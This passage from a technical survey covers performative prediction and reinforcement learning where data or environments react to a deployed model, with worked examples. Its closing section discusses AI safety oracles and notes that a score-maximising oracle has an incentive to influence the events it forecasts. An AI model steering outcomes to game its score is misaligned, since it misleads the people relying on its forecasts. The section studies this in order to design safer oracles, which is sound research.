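Perdomo and colleagues tested both procedures on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, in which 45 per cent of the people had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Following the rule given earlier, they shifted each of these features by ε times its weight in the model.

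Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient descent behaved the same way but took longer. In a version with only two features, Perdomo and colleagues could plot the performative risk as a surface. Retraining stopped near the lowest point when ε was small and jumped back and forth when it was large.

The theoretical conditions were stricter than convergence required in the simulation. The penalty gives a γ of about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the guarantee for retraining can't extend beyond an ε of 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was within that limit. None met the condition in the proof for gradient descent, but gradient descent still converged for the smaller values. Perdomo and colleagues chose ε themselves and programmed the applicants' response, so the simulation doesn't show which side of the threshold a real bank is on.

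### Procedures that aim at the optimum

A deployer can sometimes steer retraining to the optimum by changing the loss. Kabra and Patel study cases where deploying a model changes the spread of the data. Suppose the outcomes average 1 whatever the forecast θ, but their standard deviation is 0.5θ, and the loss is half the squared error. Retraining converges to θ = 1, with a risk of 0.125. The optimum is θ = 0.8, with a risk of 0.1, because a lower forecast makes the outcomes less variable. Adding a penalty of 0.125θ² to the loss makes retraining converge to 0.8 instead.

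But the deployer has to know how the data react to the model to choose that penalty. For the coin, the penalty would have to be negative, a reward of 0.25θ² for more extreme forecasts. Kabra and Patel accept that setting the penalty in practice requires good estimates of the problem's parameters.

The procedures below get information about the reaction from deployments instead, and they differ in how much the deployer must assume beforehand.

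| Procedure | What the deployer must know | What the deployer must try | When it reaches the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient with a reaction term** | The form of the data distribution | A run of slightly different models | If the performative risk is convex |
| **Trial deployments** | Only the measured loss | Many random changes to the model | If the performative risk is convex |
| **Fitted map** | A family of possible maps | A wide spread of models | If the family contains the true map |
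| **Confidence bounds** | The loss and a limit on the strength of the reaction | Models that the bounds can't rule out | If the limit is correct |

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which adds an estimate of the reaction term to gradient descent. The deployer has to know the general form of the distribution, for example that it is normal with a fixed spread, but not how its mean depends on θ.

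1. Take a few ordinary gradient steps, and after each deployment estimate the mean of the data.
2. Compare the latest models and means with earlier ones to estimate how fast the mean moves with θ. This takes at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters.
3. Use that rate and the known form of the distribution to calculate the reaction term, add it to J₂, and take a step along the full slope.

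In the coin example, the forecaster sees a tilt of 0.25 after deploying 0.2 and a tilt of 0.25625 after deploying 0.225. The tilt changed by a quarter as much as the deployed value, so the reaction term at 0.225 is −2 × 0.25 × 0.225 = −0.1125. Adding the ordinary gradient, −0.0625, gives a full slope of −0.175, which is almost three times as steep as the ordinary gradient. The full slope reaches zero only at the optimum, 0.4.

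Gradient descent without this term can set prices badly. Suppose customers buy 10 − 2θ units at price θ. With demand held fixed, a higher price always brings in more money, so gradient descent raises the price until it reaches 5 and nobody buys anything. Revenue is highest at a price of 2.5, where it is 12.5. Izzo and colleagues simulated a seller with five goods. Their method found the best prices, ordinary gradient descent settled at the stable ones, and retraining stayed at the highest price allowed for every good. In their simulated spam filter, the method lowered the performative risk by about 9 per cent compared with gradient descent, while retraining alternated between two models that were both worse than those the other methods found. In each experiment, the data had the form that the method assumes.

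This method has trouble when data react slowly, because the deployer would compare models before the data had finished responding to them. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts the method to populations whose behaviour also depends on their earlier state.

A deployer who knows nothing about the map can still compare models by deploying them. At θ = 0.3, the coin's forecaster could deploy 0.25 and 0.35, find risks of 0.181 and 0.171, and conclude that it should raise θ. With many parameters, the deployer changes the model in a random direction and uses the measured loss to estimate the slope of the risk. The slow decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' work reached its Stackelberg equilibrium this way. Miller and colleagues note that the number of samples such methods need to come within Δ of the lowest risk grows as d²/Δ², where d is the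 number of parameters.

Miller and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by fitting the distribution map first. They assume that deploying θ adds a linear shift to data that otherwise stay the same. The deployer deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the shift by least squares, then deploys the zero model to collect unshifted cases. With these, the deployer can simulate the data that any model would produce and minimise the performative risk without further deployments. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the number of samples grows only as d/Δ. With ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is 1,000 samples instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

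When applicants in the credit simulator reacted weakly, a few thousand samples were enough for the fitted map, while the trial deployments had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted very strongly (ε = 100), the fitted map lost only a little accuracy, while the trial deployments never became useful despite extensive tuning. However, the simulated applicants shift their features linearly, so the fitted map had the right form from the start.

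Both methods were also clearly more accurate than gradient descent at ε = 0.0001. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models do worse even when reactions are weak. But the gap in risk between a stable model and the optimum is at most proportional to ε, so at this value the gap should be negligible unless the weights are very large. Slow progress by gradient descent might explain the difference in accuracy instead.

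The confidence-bound method comes from research on bandits, problems in which a gambler learns which of many slot machines pays best while paying for every try. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* uses the fact that a deployer learns more than a gambler does. After deploying a, the deployer has cases from D(a) and can calculate J(a, b) for every other model b. J(a, b) differs from the performative risk of b only because the data would change if b were deployed instead, so a limit on how strongly the data react to the model also limits that difference.

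Suppose the coin's forecaster knows only that θ must lie between 0 and 0.5, and that moving the deployed model by one unit changes any model's loss by at most 0.25. Deploying θ = 0.2 gives a risk of 0.19. On the same tosses, θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25, so its performative risk is at least 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20. This is higher than 0.19, so the forecaster can rule out θ = 0 without deploying it. The loss of θ = 0.4 on these tosses is 0.21, so its performative risk could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.26, and it remains a candidate.

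The method doesn't require the performative risk to be convex, and if the data don't react to the model, one deployment with enough data is enough to find a near-optimal model. In general, the guaranteed excess risk after T deployments falls only as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d measures how widely the near-optimal models are spread and can be as large as the number of parameters. When d is 8, halving the guaranteed excess risk takes about a thousand times as many deployments.

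### When the fitted map is wrong

A fitted map needs far less data, but the family of maps may not include the true one. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, prove that the excess risk of the resulting model is at most

2 × (misspecification error + sampling error).

The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk that the best-fitting map in the family predicts. The factor of two arises because the predicted risk may be too low for the chosen model and too high for the true optimum. For a broad class of problems, the sampling error falls roughly as 1/√n with n observations, but collecting more data does not change the misspecification error.

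Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin flip that has no features. The forecaster predicts heads with probability θ, and the true chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster fits a straight line, 0.5 + kθ, to this chance. If the deployed values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted slope k approaches μ + 0.75η.

If μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the slope is 0.25 and the fitted map gives an optimum of θ = 0.75. The true optimum is θ = 1.

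| Model | θ | True chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.228 |
| **Optimum of the fitted map** | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.219 |
| **True optimum** | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Here even a wrong map beats retraining. But deploying the recommended model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the line and the true curve happen to cross at θ = 0.75, where heads comes up 68.8 per cent of the time, as the map predicts. To see the error, the forecaster has to compare the map with the results at other values of θ.

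In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, fitting a map of the wrong form quickly produced a model with some excess risk and then stopped improving, while trial deployments improved slowly. The general bound on this excess can also be very loose, allowing 0.4 when a tenth of the population behaves in ways the map doesn't describe and losses lie between 0 and 1. Lin and Zrnic warn that the approach may be of little use to a deployer who knows hardly anything about how people react to the model, and that a coarse map may misrepresent some demographic groups. Zhang and colleagues similarly bound the distance between the recommended model and the true optimum, if either the true or the predicted risk is strongly convex.

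### How hard the solutions are to compute

Anagnostides and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding a stable model above retraining's threshold comes from the problem itself, not just from the choice of algorithm. Just above εβ/γ = 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game is among the hardest problems in this class.

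Their basic construction is short. Take a continuous map T whose fixed points are hard to find. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the model and the data, and let deploying θ produce the data

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

The best refit is then z itself, so θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. A small λ keeps the ratio εβ/γ close to 1. A fast method for finding stable models could therefore be used to find the fixed points of T.

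Finding a stable model remains hard with this quadratic loss even if the data are an affine function of the model (a linear function plus a constant). In that version, each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. These limits make the problem hard, because without them one could look for a stable model by solving linear equations. If the tolerance for stability is 0.001, some hard cases have a ratio below 1.07. A fast algorithm exists for ratios slightly above 1, but the margin above 1 that it allows shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the tolerance.

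In these affine cases, the performative optimum is easy to compute once the deployer knows the map. The data are affine in θ, so the difference between model and data is too, and half its square is a convex function that standard methods can minimise quickly. The best commitment was also easy to compute in Conitzer and Sandholm's two-player games, where a Nash equilibrium was harder to find.

In strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues showed that finding Jury's best classifier is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A classifier is locally optimal if Jury can't improve it by changing its decision for any single point. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even a locally optimal classifier is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. Each improvement is easy to find,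 but reaching such a solution may take far too many of them. Their proof turns a network into a population of applicants, so that a locally optimal classifier divides the network's nodes into two groups in a way that moving one node can't improve. They leave open how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard game, and suspect that it may be easier.

These results describe the worst case, and problems like the school's choice of a single threshold remain easy. The hardness results only compare problems with one another, so if someone found fast algorithms for the whole class, these problems would not be hard after all. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a bound that holds whether or not such algorithms exist. For general maps just above the threshold, any procedure that learns only by choosing models and seeing their refits may need a number of refits that grows exponentially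 with the number of parameters.

A deployer who randomises over models can avoid the difficulty of finding a single stable one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves this for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model on the same sequence of data. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret algorithm.

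After T rounds, the deployer picks one of the T past models at random for each new use. Apart from sampling noise, this mixture produces the same data as the T rounds did. No fixed model does much better on those data, so the mixture is approximately stable. With gradient descent on convex losses, the remaining error falls as 1/√T. The proof requires no assumptions about the distribution map, so it also covers cases where a small change in the model changes the data abruptly. In Wisconsin, for example, researchers found that the chance of graduating changed abruptly at the cutoff schools used to assign extra help.

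This kind of regret compares the deployer with other models on the data that actually appeared, which is the Nash comparison. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* instead uses the Stackelberg comparison, which compares the deployer with the best model on the data that model would have produced. A forecaster who always used 0.267 for the coin would have no average regret in the Nash sense, but a regret of about 0.009 per round in the Stackelberg sense.

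## Reinforcement learning agents whose environment reacts to their policy

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions instead of making predictions. It receives a reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards after each reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Here γ is a discount factor below 1, not the curvature of a loss.

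Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, let transitions and rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose its maker compares careful and aggressive driving by picking one at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which one was picked, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower trips. The maker then releases a fleet that always drives carefully. Once other drivers know this, some cut in front, which slows the trips further and reduces the safety benefit. The trial measured the effect of careful driving while other drivers were reacting to the random mix, not to a policy of always driving carefully.

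The environment's reaction often comes from other agents, as it does here. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner can treat other agents as part of a fixed environment if their behaviour is frozen, but not if they are learning too.

### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(a, b) be the return of policy b in the environment that results from deploying policy a. V is the counterpart of the decoupled risk, except that higher is better. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the two solutions to this setting. A policy s is performatively stable if V(s, s) ≥ V(s, b) for every policy b, and a policy o is performatively optimal if V(o, o) ≥ V(b, b) for every policy b.

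They show with a single state and two actions that a stable policy can differ from the best one. If the policy chooses the first action with probability θ, that action gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and the second gives 0.5 + εθ. Suppose ε = 0.2. Whenever θ is above zero, the second action gives more, so an agent that re-optimises in the current environment switches to always choosing it. Both actions then give 0.5, so the agent has no reason to change and the policy is stable. But a policy with θ = 0.25 does better, because choosing the worse action a quarter of the time raises the second action's reward to 0.55. The first action gives 0.45, so the average is 0.525, the highest that any policy can reach.

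As in the supervised case, Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts weakly enough relative to a penalty in the objective. In supervised learning, randomising over models makes stability easy to reach whatever the distribution map. Mandal (2026) shows in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this result does not extend to reinforcement learning, because a policy also determines which states the agent visits.

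Suppose an agent can turn left for a reward of 1 or turn right into a room where one button gives a reward of 0 and another gives 10. Its policy is to turn left, and to press the first button if it enters the room. Changing only the turn would lower the return to 0, and changing only the button would have no effect because the agent never enters the room. Mandal calls such a policy locally stable, because no small change to it raises the return. It isn't globally stable, since changing both choices together would raise the return by 9.

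In this example the agent could adopt the better policy, which is globally stable. Mandal constructs an environment whose reactions allow local stability but keep every mixture of policies at least a fixed amount short of global stability. An algorithm can always approach local stability, even if the environment changes abruptly with the policy. The paper's guarantee for global stability requires a limit on how much the transitions can change, and even then a gap may remain.

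### Learning the value of each action

Many agents learn by keeping an estimate Q of the return from each action. With only one state, an agent that takes action a and receives reward r updates its estimate to

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr,

where α is the learning rate. With more states, the update adds the estimated value of what comes next. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries others.

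In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent's policy takes one box, but not what the agent will do in a particular round. It fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box therefore pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. The average return of the whole policy is

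p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

The following made-up run shows how the estimates change. The agent begins with estimates of 10 for one box and 5 for both, so it strongly prefers one box. In each round it tries both acts many times and moves each estimate halfway to the average reward. It then chooses with the softmax rule, which gives the action with the higher estimate a higher probability. (The rule's temperature, which controls how random the choice is, is 2.)

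| Round | Chance of one box | Pay for one box | Pay for both | New estimate, one box | New estimate, both | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 9.24 | 14.24 | 9.62 | 9.62 | 9.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.31 | 9.81 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.23 | 7.23 | 4.77 | 8.52 | 6.11 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.33 | 6.33 | 3.05 | 7.42 | 5.66 |

Taking both boxes yields 5 more in every round, so the agent does it more and more often, even though its average return falls each time. Trying acts at random within a round is act-level evaluation. Like a randomised experiment, it measures what each act adds while the chance of a full box stays the same. The fall in return from one round to the next reflects the policy's effect on that chance, but the update rule never compares returns across policies.

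Stale estimates can delay the drift towards taking both boxes. Suppose the agent takes its preferred action 90 per cent of the time, updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, and uses a learning rate of one half. Its estimate for one box has settled at 9. When it tries both boxes, it gets about 14, which raises its estimate for both to around 11 and makes it switch. The predictor now expects it to take both, which pays only about 6, so the estimate for both drops to about 8.7 and the agent switches back. It is comparing what each act paid when the predictor expected that act, which is close to comparing policies, but only because one of the estimates is out of date. Eventually the agent tries one box while the predictor expects both, gets about 1, and lowers its estimate for one box to 5. From then on the agent prefers to take both. With average rewards in place of random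 ones, this takes around a hundred rounds.

An agent with the same update rule can learn to take one box if the predictor foresees each individual choice. The average rewards are then the evidential expected values, which favour one box if the predictor is accurate. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version, because the reward depends only on the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment in which unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the maximum expected utility. Whether learning by trial and error favours one box therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee each choice or only the probabilities. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can at least act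 pseudo-randomly and someone who has the source code may still know the probabilities.

### Where such learners can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that the drift in the table is general. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the agent:

- **It becomes greedy.** The chance that it takes an action with a clearly lower estimate than the best one goes to zero.
- **Its estimates become accurate.** If its policy converges, the estimates converge to the true action values under that policy.

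If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that policy. If it used a worse action, the agent's estimates would eventually reveal a better one, and the agent would move away from that policy. The second assumption holds for Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods, if the agent keeps a table of values, never stops trying any action, and uses suitable learning rates. The environment must also change continuously with the policy. If the agent keeps visiting every state, the policies it can converge to are the performatively stable ones.

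In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so no agent of this kind can converge to taking one box, which earns 10. An agent that stops exploring may be able to, because it never learns what reward the untried action would give. The theorem then requires only that all the actions the agent still uses give the same reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including always taking one box and some very bad policies.

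Even this weaker test can exclude the best policy. In another example from Bell and colleagues, both actions lose 100(p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also pays a bonus of 1. The best policy is p = 0.505. But the first action pays 1 more than the second at every p, so the agent keeps raising p and moves away from the optimum.

The only ratifiable policy can also be the worst. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so its average is 0, the best possible. This policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. Only the even mixture is ratifiable, and it averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, lower than any other policy. Bell and colleagues ran two kinds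 of learner on this game, five times each. Both kept cycling through the three actions, and the cycles grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never converge.

Every continuous environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy, but learners may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits there. Choosing evenly at random is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An agent that always gives most of the probability to one action can't converge to it. A softmax agent can choose evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem that pushes it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes near.

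Some agents learn the best policy even when the environment reacts to it. Bell and colleagues changed the Damascus problem so that a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0, and one who escapes still gets 10. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Softmax agents found it reliably if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. The theorem is a problem only where the best policy and the ratifiable ones differ. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to react to the policy only in part.

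### The term missing from policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They make an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average, and less likely if it did worse. For Newcomb's problem, the ordinary policy gradient with respect to p is the difference between the two acts,

10p − (10p + 5) = −5,

so the agent lowers p until it always takes both boxes. But the return is 5 + 5p, which rises by 5 for each unit of p. The gradient has the wrong sign because it leaves out the effect of p on the predictor. In terms of V, if the predictor expects one box with probability a and the agent takes it with probability b, the return is

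V(a, b) = 5 + 10a − 5b.

The ordinary gradient contains only the −5. The +10 is the reaction term, and adding it gives the correct slope.

An agent that knows nothing about the predictor can still include this term by comparing whole policies, as the trial deployments did for supervised models. Here a policy with p = 0.4 earns 7 and one with p = 0.6 earns 8, which gives the full slope of 5. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm based on such comparisons. It tries small random changes to the policy in opposite pairs and measures each version's return in the environment that version produces.

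Chen and Huang's objective includes a bonus for random behaviour. They prove that if this bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's reaction, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the objective's optimum. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for each action equals the probability that the policy gives it. Both methods started from the policy that chooses evenly among the actions. Under that policy, every action has a reward of 0.25 and leads to the same mix of next states. With that environment held fixed, the bonus for randomness makes the even policy the best one, so retraining never left it. A policy that always picked the same action would have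 received a reward of 1 per step. Chen and Huang's algorithm moved away from the even policy and raised the return, with or without the bonus included. It used about 800,000 policy evaluations. A simulator can compute these, but each would require a deployment if the environment's reaction were unknown.

The alternative is to calculate the reaction term. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive a gradient that adds two parts to the ordinary one, to account for how rewards and transitions change with the policy. For the self-driving car, the transition part would combine the rise in the chance that someone cuts in with the reward lost by being cut off. To calculate these parts, the agent needs a model of how the environment depends on the policy, much as performative gradient descent needed the form of the data distribution.

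The transition part of the theorem contains a slip. It multiplies the change in each transition probability by the advantage of the action just taken, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average. This product averages to zero because the probabilities of the possible next states always add up to one, so increases and decreases cancel. The weight has to depend on the next state, as it does in the algorithm, which uses the rewards the agent collected after the transition.

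Basu and colleagues describe the algorithm as converging to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems leave an error that more training doesn't remove. In the most favourable case, this error is of the order of the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. That is also the highest return any policy could have, so the guarantee excludes very little. They note that the error disappears if the environment gradually stops reacting to the policy.

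Basu and colleagues ran their experiment on an 8 × 8 grid with a goal and hazards. The learner proposes a direction for each move, and a second agent, which responds to the learner's policy, may override it. Each method ran for 1,000 rounds with 20 random seeds. The new algorithm reached a return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness, while the retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0. A version of retraining that reuses data from earlier deployments didn't improve noticeably either. Retraining was by far the most stable method, as its policy hardly changed from one round to the next.

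The size of these returns is hard to interpret. The costs that Basu and colleagues list for the grid never exceed 0.55 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the total can't exceed ten times that, or 5.5. A return of 18 must therefore include something they don't describe. At most, the experiment supports the ranking of the methods. The experiment also uses only one environment, which they say is the only benchmark available for this problem.

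### An agent that chooses among whole policies

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to contain the real world. Where an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible environments, it keeps them as a set and judges a policy by how it does in the worst of them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version for problems with one state. In each round the agent does the following:

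1. It goes through a grid of candidate policies, including randomised ones.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward in every environment it considers possible. The environment may depend on the policy.
3. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward, draws an action from it, and updates its beliefs after seeing the result.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if a predictor forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor reads the policy and has accuracy α. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor forecasts this choice with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The expected reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. It rises with p when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box averages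 9 and always taking both averages 2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent made the optimal choice, taking both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy had only one possible environment, so the worst-case rule gave the same answer as an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies. The agent took one box because it evaluated each policy together with the forecast that the policy would produce. Aryal and colleagues say that the agent does better than classical decision theories, but they ran no other agent on this problem. The predictor read the same policy that the agent played, so the agent couldn't show it one policy and follow another, as the leader with the extra bit did in the prisoner's dilemma.

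They did run Bayesian agents as baselines on slot-machine problems, where the environment doesn't react to the policy. In one problem, the machine that pays more often may also carry a small risk of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a specific probability that this risk existed, while the infra-Bayesian agent left that probability unspecified. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true environment.

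| Share of environments with the danger | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| **1%** | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the large losses of a badly mistaken Bayesian agent, but gave up reward where the danger was rare. These results concern caution under uncertainty and don't show whether the agent could learn how a predictor responds to it.

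*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing agents on many environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs some ability to reflect on itself to do well across these environments. In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that didn't know the predictor's accuracy, α, could estimate it by always taking one box for a while and then always taking both for a while. The opaque box would be full in a share α of the rounds under the first policy and 1 − α under the second. Mixing the two acts within a single policy wouldn't reveal the accuracy this way, because the box would be full equally often for both acts.

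## The case for each solution

The Stackelberg solution, also called the performative optimum, has the lowest performative risk by definition, so it is the better choice if all that matters is a low loss after deployment. The Nash solution has to be defended on other grounds, such as whether people can rely on the predictions or how the search for a lower loss affects them.

### The echo chamber

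Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an online echo chamber, whose members are reassured by hearing their own opinions repeated, because a stable model looks best on data that it helped to produce. A forecaster who always uses the coin's stable model sees heads as often as forecast. However many flips the forecaster recorded, the records would look the same if the coin had a fixed tilt of 0.267 and didn't react to forecasts. The stable model would be the best one for that fixed coin, but a more extreme forecast would do better with the coin that reacts.

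Miller and colleagues simulated a regression in which deploying a model shifts everyone's outcome. When the reaction was weak (ε = 0.01), gradient methods for finding a stable model came close to the lowest performative risk. When it was strong (ε = 100), these methods made no progress, while trial deployments and a fitted map both did much better.

A version with one feature shows how a stable model can do so badly. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be x plus noise plus 2θ, where θ is the weight that the deployed model gives to x. On any fixed data the best weight is 1, because moving all the outcomes by the same amount doesn't change how they vary with x. Retraining therefore goes straight to 1 and stays there. If the loss is half the squared error, the shift then adds 2²/2 = 2 to the risk. The optimum is 0.2, where the worse fit and the smaller shift together add only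 0.4. (A model with a constant term could absorb the shift, and the gap would disappear.)

A deployer may also care about more than accuracy, as when a lender wants few defaults as well as good predictions. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty h that depends only on the data, so that the loss of model b on the data from model a becomes J(a, b) + h(a). When a is fixed, the penalty is the same for every b, so it changes neither retraining nor the stable models. It can change the optimum, which now minimises J(θ, θ) + h(θ).

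In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper adds 0.1 to its loss whenever a run happens. Its best forecast of the chance of a run falls from 100 to 3 per cent, and the actual chance falls from 95 to 8 per cent. The stable forecasts are still 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

### Forecasts that people can rely on

The newspaper's new forecast of 3 per cent is better for depositors, but it is false, because the true figure is 8 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues judge a forecast's honesty by whether it comes true, because readers can't draw useful conclusions from a forecast that may be far from the truth. In their simulations with five outcomes, the optimal forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, about the same distance as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Readers who knew how the forecaster exaggerated could try to correct for it, but they would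 then react differently to the forecast, which would change the optimum again.

This argument applies best to probability forecasts, where the forecaster can announce any probabilities. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that machine learning usually limits the choice to a family of models that may not include a perfect one. The school that accepts every child with 60 books at home has a stable rule, but it wrongly accepts ten poor students.

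Stability is also easier to check than optimality, because a deployer's records may not show how the data react to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats past predictions as an extra input and learns how outcomes depend on both the features and the prediction. This can work if the deployer randomised its predictions suitably or if the predictions took only discrete values. The method's guarantees do not hold if each prediction was a continuous, deterministic function of the features.

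A bank that calculates scores in this way may not be able to tell how many high-risk applicants defaulted because they were risky and how many because a high score made their loans expensive. It could find out by randomly charging similar customers different rates, as the Mexican bank did, but some customers would then pay more because of the experiment.

Guessing the reaction wrong can also increase the risk. If the coin's forecaster switches from 0.267 to 0.4, the risk falls from 0.179 to 0.170 if the coin reacts, but rises to 0.197 if the coin stays fixed.

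### Learning and steering

In their work on performative power, Hardt and colleagues express the earlier split between learning and steering as a formula. If the current data come from model a and the firm deploys model b,

J(b, b) = J(a, b) + [J(b, b) − J(a, b)].

A firm lowers the first term by learning and the bracketed term by steering. Hardt and colleagues say a firm that only learns is like a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

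A stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so a firm that switches from it to the optimum gains only by steering, that is, by changing the data. Anyone who objects to steering as such therefore objects to the whole of that gain.

One objection is that people may not want to become easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues describe a video platform that forecasts each channel's revenue. The platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their audiences become more predictable, or recommend addictive videos to increase viewing. The bank run is a more extreme case because, without the penalty, the newspaper minimizes its expected error by making a run almost certain.

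But a firm that only learns still changes the outcomes it predicts. In the lending example, 10 per cent of customers defaulted under the optimum and 20 per cent under the stable model. A bank that only refitted its model didn't aim for the higher default rate, but its customers were worse off than if it had steered. Whether steering for accuracy helps or harms people depends on whether the outcomes that are easy to predict are also good for them.

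The same distinction applies to steering for profit, which courts and regulators already deal with. In 2021 the General Court of the European Union found that Google had favoured its own comparison shopping service by displaying it more prominently than competing services. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges in a complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away" from offers outside its Buy Box.

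Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much power a search engine might have over a shopping site. In online experiments, consistently moving the top result down the page diverted up to 66 per cent of its traffic. They assume that the effect is a fifth smaller for a site in either of the top two places, that the site gets 80 per cent of its search traffic from Google, and that it holds one of those places for 70 per cent of its Google traffic. Google could then influence about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic. Another site's traffic shares could be different, so the figure mainly illustrates the method.

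### Predictors that look for fixed points

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that answer questions or make forecasts but don't pursue goals. If people act on the forecasts, an oracle that maximises its score has a reason to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an oracle would probably be safer if it looked for fixed points, another name for performatively stable forecasts. Such an oracle reports what it believes, so people have better information to act on. It also doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal, such as making the future more certain. Its users could limit their questions to those with a single, safe fixed point.

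An oracle might behave this way if it learned only from historical data. It could learn to match its forecasts to its model of the world without considering how those forecasts would affect the world. If the world model then included the effect of each forecast, the forecast would match the model's prediction only at a fixed point.

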